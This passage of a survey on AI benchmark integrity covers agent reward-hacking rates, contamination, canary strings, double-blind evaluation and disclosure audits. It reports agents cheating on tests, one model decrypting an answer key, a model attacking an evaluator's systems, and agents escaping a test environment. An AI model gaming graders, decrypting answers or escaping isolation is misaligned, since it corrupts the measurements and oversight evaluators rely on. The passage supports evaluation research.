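| Zhong and colleagues, contradictory LiveCodeBench tests | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, contradictory SWE-bench tests | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe rule | 22 models | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| Prasad and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Prasad and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |

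The evidence is mixed on whether a rule works best when it names the forbidden act, so that the model doesn't have to work out what counts as cheating. That explanation would fit the modest effect in BaitBench, where the agent has to recognise that a common statistical method is invalid for the task. But o3 ignored such a rule on RE-Bench and responded to a threat. Dreadnode's severe rule combined a list of forbidden acts with a threat, so we can't tell from its results which of the two mattered.

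*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests agents in games and reports that stricter rules lowered the cheating rate for all five models, but never to zero. Other kinds of warning work less consistently. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) borrows the idea of a "guardian" from criminology, meaning someone whose presence discourages an offence. A guardian cue in the instructions cut GPT-5.6's cheating rate from 97% to 75% but had no clear effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. Repeated failure and criticism raised the rate across these three models from 68% to 86%. The researchers chose most of these comparisons after seeing their results, so the findings need to be replicated.

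Instructions can also encourage cheating by accident. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to cheat on it. Some agents were also told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, which many evaluators would consider a neutral description of the grading. Agents who worked alone and were told this cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents who worked in teams, were not told this, and had no earlier work by teammates to look at cheated in 4 of 68.

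### Separating training from the environment

If models behave differently in the same environment, the difference must come from the models. In Vaid's experiments, agents could sometimes see a teammate's cheat that the record listed as accepted. After seeing one such example, 96% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

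That contrast does not show which part of a model's development is responsible. Comparing versions of one model before and after a stage of training gives better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of open models in eight settings, most of which involve no programming. In one setting, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of cheating in every pair, by 32% to 170%.

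On average, the increase was about 300% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Training on programming problems may have rewarded similar shortcuts, and may also have made the models able to carry them out. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that earlier versions of the models sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

Thaman's comparison of V3 with R1-Zero supports the same conclusion and has a similar weakness, because the two models differ in all their later training, not just in the use of reinforcement learning. The breakdown by type of task is also hard to interpret. With ten examples of six steps each, a single case of cheating would give a rate of 1.7%, but Thaman reports rates as low as 0.4% for V3. This discrepancy is too small to reverse the overall gap between the two models.

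How often a model cheats depends partly on its environment. Thaman ran the same models again after restricting access to files, protecting the grader and checking each step. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, METR found an even larger difference, with reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and more than 30% on RE-Bench.

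Predicting whether a model will take a shortcut requires knowing both the model and its instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of attempts to take the shortcut in Dreadnode's baseline, 65.2%, but made none under the severe rule. Qwen3 Coder Next made attempts on 17.4% of tasks under all three sets of instructions. The ranking of the two models therefore reverses between the baseline and the severe rule.

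### Whether more capable models cheat more

On ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more often, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Later studies do not support a general rule. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but o3 cheated 11.8% of the time and Claude never did. In Dreadnode's baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 tasks, but Claude tried to cheat on three times as many tasks as GPT-5.5. Neither Dreadnode nor AISI found a clear relationship between ability and cheating, and AISI attributes much of the difference in cheating to how developers train their models.

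Greater ability could also make a model better at finding shortcuts while reducing its need for them. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, the rate of shortcut use rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the models that started at zero, the individual increases are too small to be conclusive. Zhong and colleagues, however, found more cheating on impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a project before it can cheat on it, and that understanding a complex project takes longer.

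More reasoning does not reliably reduce cheating either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at two levels of reasoning effort. All six cheated more overall at the higher level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also cheated less with more reasoning in at least one setting.

### From planted shortcuts to ordinary benchmarks

Six models appear in both BaitBench, where the shortcuts are planted, and Dreadnode's study, where the shortcuts are published solutions and other leaks already present in an ordinary benchmark. The table compares how often each model took shortcuts in the two studies when there was no rule against cheating.

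| Model | BaitBench | Dreadnode, attempts on Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 21.7% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about zero. GPT-5.4 has the highest rate on Cybench and the second lowest on BaitBench. Six models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but these results don't support using one test to predict the other. The tests also involve different kinds of shortcut, so a model that avoids looking up answers may still use a flawed statistical method.

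The level of cheating carries over no better than the ranking. A planted test makes a shortcut available on every task, which an ordinary benchmark usually does not. As a rough guide,

cheating rate = share of tasks with a usable shortcut × share of those on which the model takes it.

*EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR found reward hacking by GPT-5 in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) on its ordinary tasks. On ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value, GPT-5 took shortcuts 76% of the time. Both rates may be accurate. If GPT-5 took shortcuts equally often on METR's tasks with such an error, only 3% of the tasks would need to have one to produce the 2.3% rate. But benchmarks designed to detect reward hacking don't always give higher rates than ordinary tasks, and *EvilGenie*'s own programming benchmark found a rate of only 0.7% on its unambiguous tasks.

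Prasad and colleagues looked for cheating in more realistic research before they built BaitBench. They ran five agents on autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent repeatedly tries to improve the training of a small language model. None clearly cheated, even when put under pressure or given impossible targets. On PostTrainBench, where agents improve a language model's score on a given test, the researchers saw no cheating in four runs with the original rules. After they removed the rules against specific kinds of cheating, they saw it in four of five runs. The samples are small, and the models and time limits differed, but the results show that BaitBench's 57.1% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary research.

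Planted tests are more useful for finding out what a model might do when a real benchmark has the same fault. AISI once set a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. It failed, but set off a security alert. ImpossibleBench makes tasks impossible deliberately, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro show that tasks which reject correct work are common. However, both of those benchmarks hide their tests, so models have much less opportunity to satisfy a faulty one.

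## What preventive measures achieve

Designers and evaluators can take several precautions before a run, such as hiding the tests, keeping the tasks out of training data, and keeping the answers out of the test environment. Most address only one or two of the four faults, and some make another fault worse.

### Canary strings, filters and encryption

A canary string is marker text that lets developers filter out benchmark files, and it takes almost no effort to add. The idea began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, according to the online post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. Many later benchmarks included BIG-bench's string in their own, so that developers who filtered for the original would also remove the newer benchmarks.

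A canary string works only if developers filter out the documents that contain it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an earlier post by the same author, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reliably reproduce BIG-bench's string, and inferred that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That inference is too strong, because the string also appears in articles about evaluation that contain no test questions. But if a model can reproduce the string, its developer failed to remove every document containing it. GPT-4 and several Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.5, have also reproduced it.

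Google filters for the text of benchmark questions instead of trying to remove documents that contain the string. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini, replying to the later post, calls this the stronger method because it catches a copied question even when the string is not nearby. The post's author objects that it misses any benchmark Google has not thought to exclude. Both points seem right, and a developer can run both filters.

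Neither filter reliably catches rewording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for passages with the same meaning as test items, and found that contamination was still widespread. Other steps in preparing the data can make a leak worse. Developers often use a classifier to select high-quality web pages, and *Gaperon* (2025) found that some classifiers rank benchmark questions near the top. If a developer keeps the top-ranked 5% of documents and a leaked question is among them, the question becomes about 20 times (1 ÷ 0.05) as likely to appear in a given batch of training data. The classifier used for OLMo 2 had this effect, while *Gaperon*'s own did not noticeably favour test items.

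A canary can also help detect a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, attaches a 28-character string to every item in its private set and searches models' output for it. The search tolerates small errors, so a copy with one wrong character still counts as a 96% match. But the same string is in the benchmark's public repository, so a model that recites it may have trained only on the public files. A second string, used only in the private set, would make a match much stronger evidence that the private set had leaked.

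Encryption prevents accidental copying but does not stop an agent from deliberately decrypting the answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp's answer key. The password was the benchmark's canary string, according to Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis*. CAISI suggests that designers could release solutions only on request, which is safer but slows the reviewers who need them to judge transcripts.

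### Private and newly written tasks

A held-out set keeps test items out of training data for as long as it stays private. Testing a closed model puts that privacy at risk, because the evaluator sends every question to the developer's servers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that questions can leak by accident even when there are contracts and promises not to keep logs. The evaluator can limit the damage by withholding the answers, since seeing a task without its solution did not raise scores in the deliberate-contamination experiment on code tasks. But a developer that wanted to cheat could still have people, or a stronger model, work out the answers.

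Newly written tasks avoid contamination for any model whose training data end before the tasks appear. *Harness or Model?* (2026) set a date limit by taking the latest training cutoff among all the models planned for testing (31 January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.8) and adding 30 days. The new problems in one part of its private coding suite all date from after that limit, 2 March.

Before each run, software checked that the provider was serving the intended model, since an unannounced switch to a newer one could undo the precaution. The researchers also asked models for their cutoffs, but DeepSeek's model gave three different dates between July 2023 and July 2024, so they treated such answers as advisory. They concede that a list of cutoffs cannot rule out exposure through unrecorded channels. They also put canary strings in the tasks, but never tested whether the models could recite them.

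Another approach is to use unanswered questions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. At the start there were no solutions to leak, and a proof checker is much harder to exploit than a test that compares answers. A mistake in translating a problem into Lean could still create a broken task. Nobody knows how many of the problems models could feasibly solve, so a low score is hard to interpret. Later models could also copy any proofs that are published.

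Refreshing any benchmark has a similar cost. Designers have to keep writing tasks, and scores on different versions are no longer directly comparable.

### Private benchmarks and saturation

Some evidence seems to suggest that secrecy achieves little. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied 60 text-based benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest score anyone has reached. Their index is

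*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference.

The saturation index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. With a threshold of 0.7, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks tended to have higher values, and the saturated share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant. The researchers advise designers not to rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence.

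The comparison has very little statistical power because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If 29 of the 60 are saturated, four picked at random will all be unsaturated 6.5% of the time. So on a simple count, even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The index also describes the leaderboards at one moment and does not measure how fast a benchmark became saturated.

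One of the study's clearer findings is that larger tests are less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated. To calculate the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, *S* is 0.86 on a test of 400 questions, which counts as saturated, and 0.47 on a test of 10,000, which does not. Using the full number of questions would keep the benchmarks in much the same order, but only 18% of them would stay in the same one of the study's five categories.

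Even a much larger study of this kind would reveal little about contamination, because saturation measures how close models' scores are, not how they were achieved. If five models legitimately solve 95% of a private test, the test is saturated even though every score is accurate. A leak that reaches all the leading models will push their scores together, but a leak that reaches only one can spread them apart and make the benchmark look less saturated. The study does support the more modest conclusion that secrecy doesn't keep a benchmark useful indefinitely. Models improve, and developers can train them on similar tasks without seeing the hidden ones.

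### FrontierMath and its owner

Keeping a benchmark private also requires everyone else to trust whoever holds it. The best-known example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on it, while other models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

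According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before the o3 launch. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was involved. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch apologised.

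Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But according to The Decoder, he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. OpenAI could still use the problems to choose between versions of a model without training on them. Its competitors did not have this option, because Epoch needed OpenAI's written consent to share the problems.

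Later results give some evidence on whether access helped. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, and Epoch withholds the other 20. In two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI could see (11%) at least once. One would expect the opposite if access had raised the score. However, eight successes are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the withheld problems may have been easier. The result also isn't direct evidence about o3, whose score started the dispute.

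Secrecy also made the benchmark's faults harder for outsiders to find. In an earlier analysis of how many problems models could solve, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In June 2026 it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only 12 problems are now public, so hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could have carried out an audit like those of SWE-bench Verified.

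### Testing a model without seeing it

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind AI evaluations. Its main partner was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit evaluator. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts.

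The method relies on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and both parties check that this is the software they agreed on.
2. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the evaluation code.
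3. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, provided that a program confirms that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they have agreed on.

AVERI used this procedure to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. In a safety test, the developer training its model to refuse those particular prompts is a greater worry than the model memorising answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes the software that coordinates the process. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind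 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's institute in 2024 used only public material, so neither had anything to hide from the other.

Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure can be carried out, but not that it changes results. The protection was also weaker than the word "enclave" suggests. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but in the pilot the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and ran the service that signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of the code for running Gemini was proprietary, and the team could neither open all of it to inspection nor restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. Nothing suggests that Google read the prompts, but AVERI had to trust it not to, which the enclave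 was supposed to make unnecessary. Running the test on another company's cloud would reduce that dependence.

The method requires less than 5% more computation, according to a 2023 Nvidia figure cited by Trask and colleagues. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort. The pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor, and the method has yet to be extended to the largest models, which need many connected machines.

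Double-blind testing prevents questions from entering the training data through the test itself. It can't help if the material behind the questions is already public, and it makes broken tasks harder to challenge, since a developer who never sees the prompts can't point out the faulty ones.

### Keeping answers out of the run

None of these measures stops an agent from finding an answer that someone has left in its working files. The obvious remedy is to remove later version history and leftover solutions, which has little downside because an agent doesn't need them to solve the task honestly. This is not enough when the agent can get the same answer from the web, as Poolside found when its agents turned to GitHub and web archives.

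Cutting off the network closes that route but makes tests somewhat less realistic. CAISI found that agents in its evaluations used the internet most often to install software packages. In hacking tests, agents also read documentation and consulted FactorDB, a database of factored numbers useful for breaking weak encryption. A human attacker would do the same, so a fully offline test could underestimate what a model can do in practice. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but in hacking tests it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

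The evaluator must choose that list carefully. If a task is to fix a bug in a package, the site that distributes the package may also offer the fixed version. Scores are also hard to compare when evaluators make different choices. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. Because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly recommend either setting, CAISI learned of the difference from the other evaluators' published transcripts.

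Isolation can also fail. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, and Angulo and colleagues note that the transcripts were altered. Reading transcripts is therefore not enough to check an agent that may have escaped. Evaluators also need to monitor the environment's boundary from outside, although this detects breaches rather than preventing them.

### Protecting the grader and enforcing rules

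Even in a separate container, a grader can accept bad work if its tests are too loose. CAISI suggests making the tests stricter by adding hidden ones that check different values from those the agent can see. Hidden tests catch a program that stores the expected answers instead of calculating them, but not a copied fix, which passes because it is correct. They can also create broken tasks, as the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified did, unless the designer checks that the instructions state everything the tests require.

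Clear instructions reduce cheating in many experiments, but Angulo and colleagues do not count them as a control, because the integrity of a test should not depend on whether the model being tested obeys. CAISI enforces its rules after the run. Its old instructions for CVE-Bench forbade looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, which ruled out reading the program's source code, a normal step for a human researcher. The new rules allow this but forbid published analyses and attack code. Under these rules, an attempt also fails if it crashes the server by some other means. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms in CAISI's transcript reviews.

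If violations are rare, CAISI suggests reviewing transcripts to find the affected runs and discarding them. If violations are common, a judge model can check every run and mark those with violations as failures. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 runs, ten of them by cheating. Marking those ten as failures gives a score of 60%, while discarding them gives 60 out of 90, or 67%. Marking them as failures assumes the model could not have solved the ten tasks honestly, while discarding them assumes it would have done about as well on them as on the rest. Repeating the ten runs with the shortcut closed would show how many of those tasks the model can solve honestly.

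An automatic judge also makes mistakes. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged 16% of clean transcripts. If a judge wrongly failed honest runs at that rate, a model that honestly solved 80% of tasks would score 67%. A person should therefore check the flagged runs wherever there are few enough to read.

Broken tasks, the remaining fault, need auditing and repair. But a repair can cause honest work to be rejected, as some of BenchJack's patches did. The table shows each measure's effect on the four faults, with a dash for little or no direct effect.

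| Measure | Training contamination | Solution contamination | Grader gaming | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary strings and text filters | Reduce it if developers use them | – | – | – |
| Encrypted files | Prevent accidental copying | Stop ordinary searches, not a determined agent | – | – |
| Held-out set | Prevents direct leaks while it stays private | Keeps the designer's answers off the web | – | Harder for outsiders to find |
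| Newly written tasks | Prevent direct leaks to models trained earlier | Help until someone posts the answers | – | Can introduce new errors |
| Double-blind testing | Keeps prompts from the developer | – | – | Harder for the developer to challenge |
| Removing history and leftover files | – | Closes sources inside the environment | – | – |
| Working offline or with listed sites | – | Closes most sources on the web | – | Can block legitimate methods |
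| Separate grader | – | Keeps the grader's files out of reach | Stops tampering, not weak tests | – |
| Extra hidden tests | – | – | Catch stored answers | Can reject correct work |
| Rules enforced after the run | – | Remove the cases reviewers catch | Remove the cases reviewers catch | Can fail honest runs |
| Audit and repair | – | Finds leaked answers | Closes known exploits | Fixes known faults, but may add new ones |

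## Surveys of what is disclosed with a score

Knowing what each precaution can do helps readers only if they can tell which ones an evaluator took. Designers of machine-learning tests used to supply both the training data and the test data, but developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it private. Evaluators also decide whether to publish their transcripts and settings. Outsiders therefore depend on what developers and evaluators report, which they usually can't verify.

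Surveys of disclosure count how often developers report a precaution, such as filtering training data. They do not show how often developers take it, since a developer may filter its data thoroughly and never mention it.

### Nine models out of thirty

The first systematic count dates from October 2024. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered 30 developers. For each one, the researchers took the latest flagship model with published results on public benchmarks and searched its papers, technical reports and websites for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap". A model passed if its training data were public, or if the developer had published overlap figures for the benchmarks it reported and clearly described how it calculated them. The researchers gave every developer that failed a chance to respond.

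Nine models passed. Four had public training data, and the developers of the other five, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1, had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data. Of the 21 that failed, 20 had no analysis, and the other was Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which Google had given too few details of its method. Three more developers supplied new information after the researchers contacted them.

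A pass did not show that a developer's analysis was sound, because Zhang and colleagues did not assess the quality of the methods, which they describe as inconsistent, opaque and often not comprehensive. GPT-4 passed, yet it is also their leading example of a misleading score. OpenAI had reported a strong result on Codeforces programming problems and no contamination, but GPT-4 later turned out to solve all of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap figures would have exposed cases like this, but GPT-4's pass suggests that a published analysis does not always do so.

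They compare overlap figures to confidence intervals, which statisticians are expected to publish with their results. But a reader can calculate a rough interval from a score and the number of tasks, whereas nobody outside the company can calculate the overlap. This strengthens the case for reporting the overlap, but it also means readers have to take the figure on trust.

### What has changed since 2024

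For a much larger survey in *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They looked mainly at the settings needed to repeat a test, not at training data. Each entry covered one model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting, such as the output length limit or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

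Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied 0.0%. The real difference may be smaller, because much of the collection comes from leaderboards and evaluation software logs, and a setting that a developer gives only in a technical report could count as missing.

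For 98.2% of all combinations of model and metric, only one party had reported a result, so most scores can't be checked against another party's. Where several organisations had scored the same model with the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues applied the 5% threshold to benchmarks of every size, so some of the differences on small benchmarks may be due to chance.

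Developers still leave out much of this information at major launches. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the same week of September 2026. Judging by the published scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubts that such comparisons mean much, because developers often publish scores with very little information about the prompts, tools and sampling behind them.

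### The 41-document audit

Angulo and colleagues, who distinguish five types of contamination, tested in August 2026 how completely organisations disclose the information relevant to each type. They sampled 41 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks), 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by outside evaluators. Three were unsuitable, so the results cover 38.

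Two coders who had not helped design the study read each document. They assessed only the first capability score in the main text, even if the document described a later one better, because the aim was to measure typical practice. They marked each of eight items as fully reported, mentioned without enough detail, left out or not applicable. For six of the items, the table gives the share of documents that fully reported each one, with the share that at least mentioned it in brackets.

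| Item | System cards | Benchmark papers | Outside evaluators' reports | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation budget | 0% (100%) | 21% (95%) | 14% (71%) | 13% (92%) |
| Direct contamination | 0% (0%) | 11% (37%) | 0% (14%) | 5% (21%) |
| Derivative contamination | 0% (0%) | 0% (21%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (11%) |
| Temporal contamination | 0% (17%) | 16% (16%) | 0% (14%) | 8% (16%) |
| Distributional contamination | 0% (0%) | 16% (21%) | 0% (0%) | 8% (11%) |
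| Acquired contamination | 0% (44%) | 0% (40%) | 14% (29%) | 5% (38%) |

The elicitation budget is the amount of effort the evaluator allowed the model, such as the number of attempts. A document counted as reporting it fully if it identified the harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) and stated at least two of four details: the harness's version, the budget, the number of attempts, and how the attempts were combined into a score. A document could therefore pass without stating a budget, or give an exact token limit and fail because it didn't identify the harness, so the 13% is not exactly the share that stated a budget.

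These details can change a score considerably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it revised the older Opus 4.6's score on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, from 66.6 to 73.8. The model was the same, but Anthropic had adjusted the harness to draw out more of its ability.

No document fully covered all five types of contamination, and no system card fully reported any of the eight items. Angulo and colleagues predicted that system cards would report elicitation budgets more often than benchmark papers do, but found the reverse. They attribute the gaps in system cards to limited space, since one card may cover dozens of evaluations. The rule about the first score also counts against these cards, because a developer that carefully checks its coding benchmarks for contamination gets no credit for this if the card opens with a science test.

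The "none of 38" result is less damning than it sounds, because the documents' writers had never seen this classification, and derivative contamination, where the model has seen the source material behind a question, had no established name. The 5% for direct contamination is more worrying, since developers have known about leaked test questions for years. It does not show a decline from the 2024 figure of nine in 30, however, because the earlier survey credited a model for disclosures about any of its reported benchmarks.

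### How much the coders disagreed

The coders often reached different verdicts. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the matches two people would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Averaged over the eight items, with partial credit for near misses, observed agreement was 0.759 and chance agreement was 0.693. The corrected figure is therefore (0.759 − 0.693) ÷ (1 − 0.693), or about 0.21, which is also the median for the individual items. When one coder reassessed some documents, agreement with the earlier verdicts was 0.84, but with only five documents this is a rough guide to the best result one could expect.

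Kappa can be low even when coders mostly agree. The coders gave the same verdict on derivative contamination for 79% of the documents, yet kappa was zero because almost every verdict was "absent", so chance alone would have produced about as many matches. Agreement on that item was 0.89 on a second statistic that is less sensitive to this problem. The low kappa is no reason to doubt that such disclosures are rare, but the study had too few examples to show whether coders would recognise one.

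For acquired contamination, however, agreement was poor by both measures. The coders disagreed about when the item applied, and many of their disputes were over whether the model had any way of reaching an answer during the run. A clarification sent to both coders did not resolve these disputes. The share of relevant documents that fully disclosed their controls ranges from 0% to 45%, depending on whose verdicts are used, and the published figure of 5% represents a single document.

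The 13% for elicitation budgets is also uncertain. The two coders disagreed about whether 11 documents identified the harness well enough, and an author of the study ruled that all 11 were partial disclosures. If they had all counted as full disclosures, the rate would have been 16 of 38, or 42%. Some of the disagreement must have arisen because the coders chose different scores to assess in 10 of the 35 documents they both included.

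Neither coder found a full disclosure of derivative contamination in any document, so the finding that no document covers all five types still holds. The exact percentages for the other items are much less reliable.

### A form that accepts "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a short form with each score. It has four fields:

- **Strata:** results for separate groups of tasks, such as rare and common diseases, which an average can hide.
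- **Elicitation budget:** the harness, its version, the effort allowed, the number of attempts and how they were combined.
- **Contamination controls:** one entry for each of the five types, marked "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
- **Regeneration:** whether the designer has published a procedure for producing fresh tasks.

"Unknown" is a valid entry because requiring a definite answer would encourage guesses about closed models and penalise evaluators for being candid. The evaluator should still say whether nobody outside the developer could verify the answer, the evaluator did not check, or the information is confidential. For direct, derivative and temporal contamination, the developer often holds the missing information. Evaluators can investigate the other two types themselves by altering the tasks and reading the transcripts, so "unknown" for those types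 usually means they didn't check.

The entry for acquired contamination is easy to get wrong. In one of the form's worked examples, a genetics test, the evaluator disabled the network, reviewed the transcripts and entered "controlled". But nobody had monitored the test's isolation from outside, so under the form's rules the entry should be "unknown".

The form records what evaluators say they did, so readers cannot tell from it whether an entry is true. Its designers warn that it could become a ritual in which people write "controlled" five times without evidence. They have not yet tested whether evaluators can fill it in correctly or whether readers understand it.

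### Footnotes in model releases

Developers disclose some of these problems, often in footnotes. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the results table has an asterisk beside SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra quotes the attached note: "labs have noted evidence of memorization". The asterisk applies to the whole row, in which GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%. Readers can't tell from the table whether memorization explains any of that gap. The 58.6% also appears in the main text, without the warning.

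A week earlier, Anthropic had been more specific about Opus 4.7. It said in a footnote that screens for memorisation had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench, and that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 held when those problems were excluded. It did not give the number of flagged problems or the adjusted scores. The lead suggests progress from one Claude model to the next, but if both models had memorised the same fixes, both scores could be too high while the gap stayed the same. A buyer comparing Opus with another company's model therefore needs the adjusted score.

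Poolside disclosed much more about its Laguna models, after catching one of them copying fixes during training. It found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating. It removed any leaked version history and ran every reported test on the repaired versions. A judge model then searched the runs for known ways of cheating, and people reviewed the results. Poolside also reported its harness, the temperature, the limit of 500 steps per task and the computing power available, and it averaged four runs of each benchmark.

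Even so, it reports only that it found no "significant" reward hacking, without a count or the judge's error rate. Its comparison table also takes most competitors' scores from their own announcements. If those companies used the unrepaired benchmarks, their models could have copied answers that were unavailable to Laguna.

### Benchmarks that only one company can inspect

Developers also publish scores on internal benchmarks, which readers have even less information to judge. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, a set of coding tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours, and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* points out that there are no scores from other companies' models for comparison.

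In Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7, Cursor's chief executive reports that the model scored 70% on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, up from 58% for Opus 4.6. The benchmark's tasks come from private code, but according to a note from July 2026, the training data of xAI's model Grok 4.5 had included Cursor's codebase, which helped the model on CursorBench. Keeping code off the web does not protect a benchmark if the code reaches a developer some other way. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the problem without the disclosure, because they could not search the training data or test whether the model had memorized questions they had never seen.

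### No leaderboard without an audit trail

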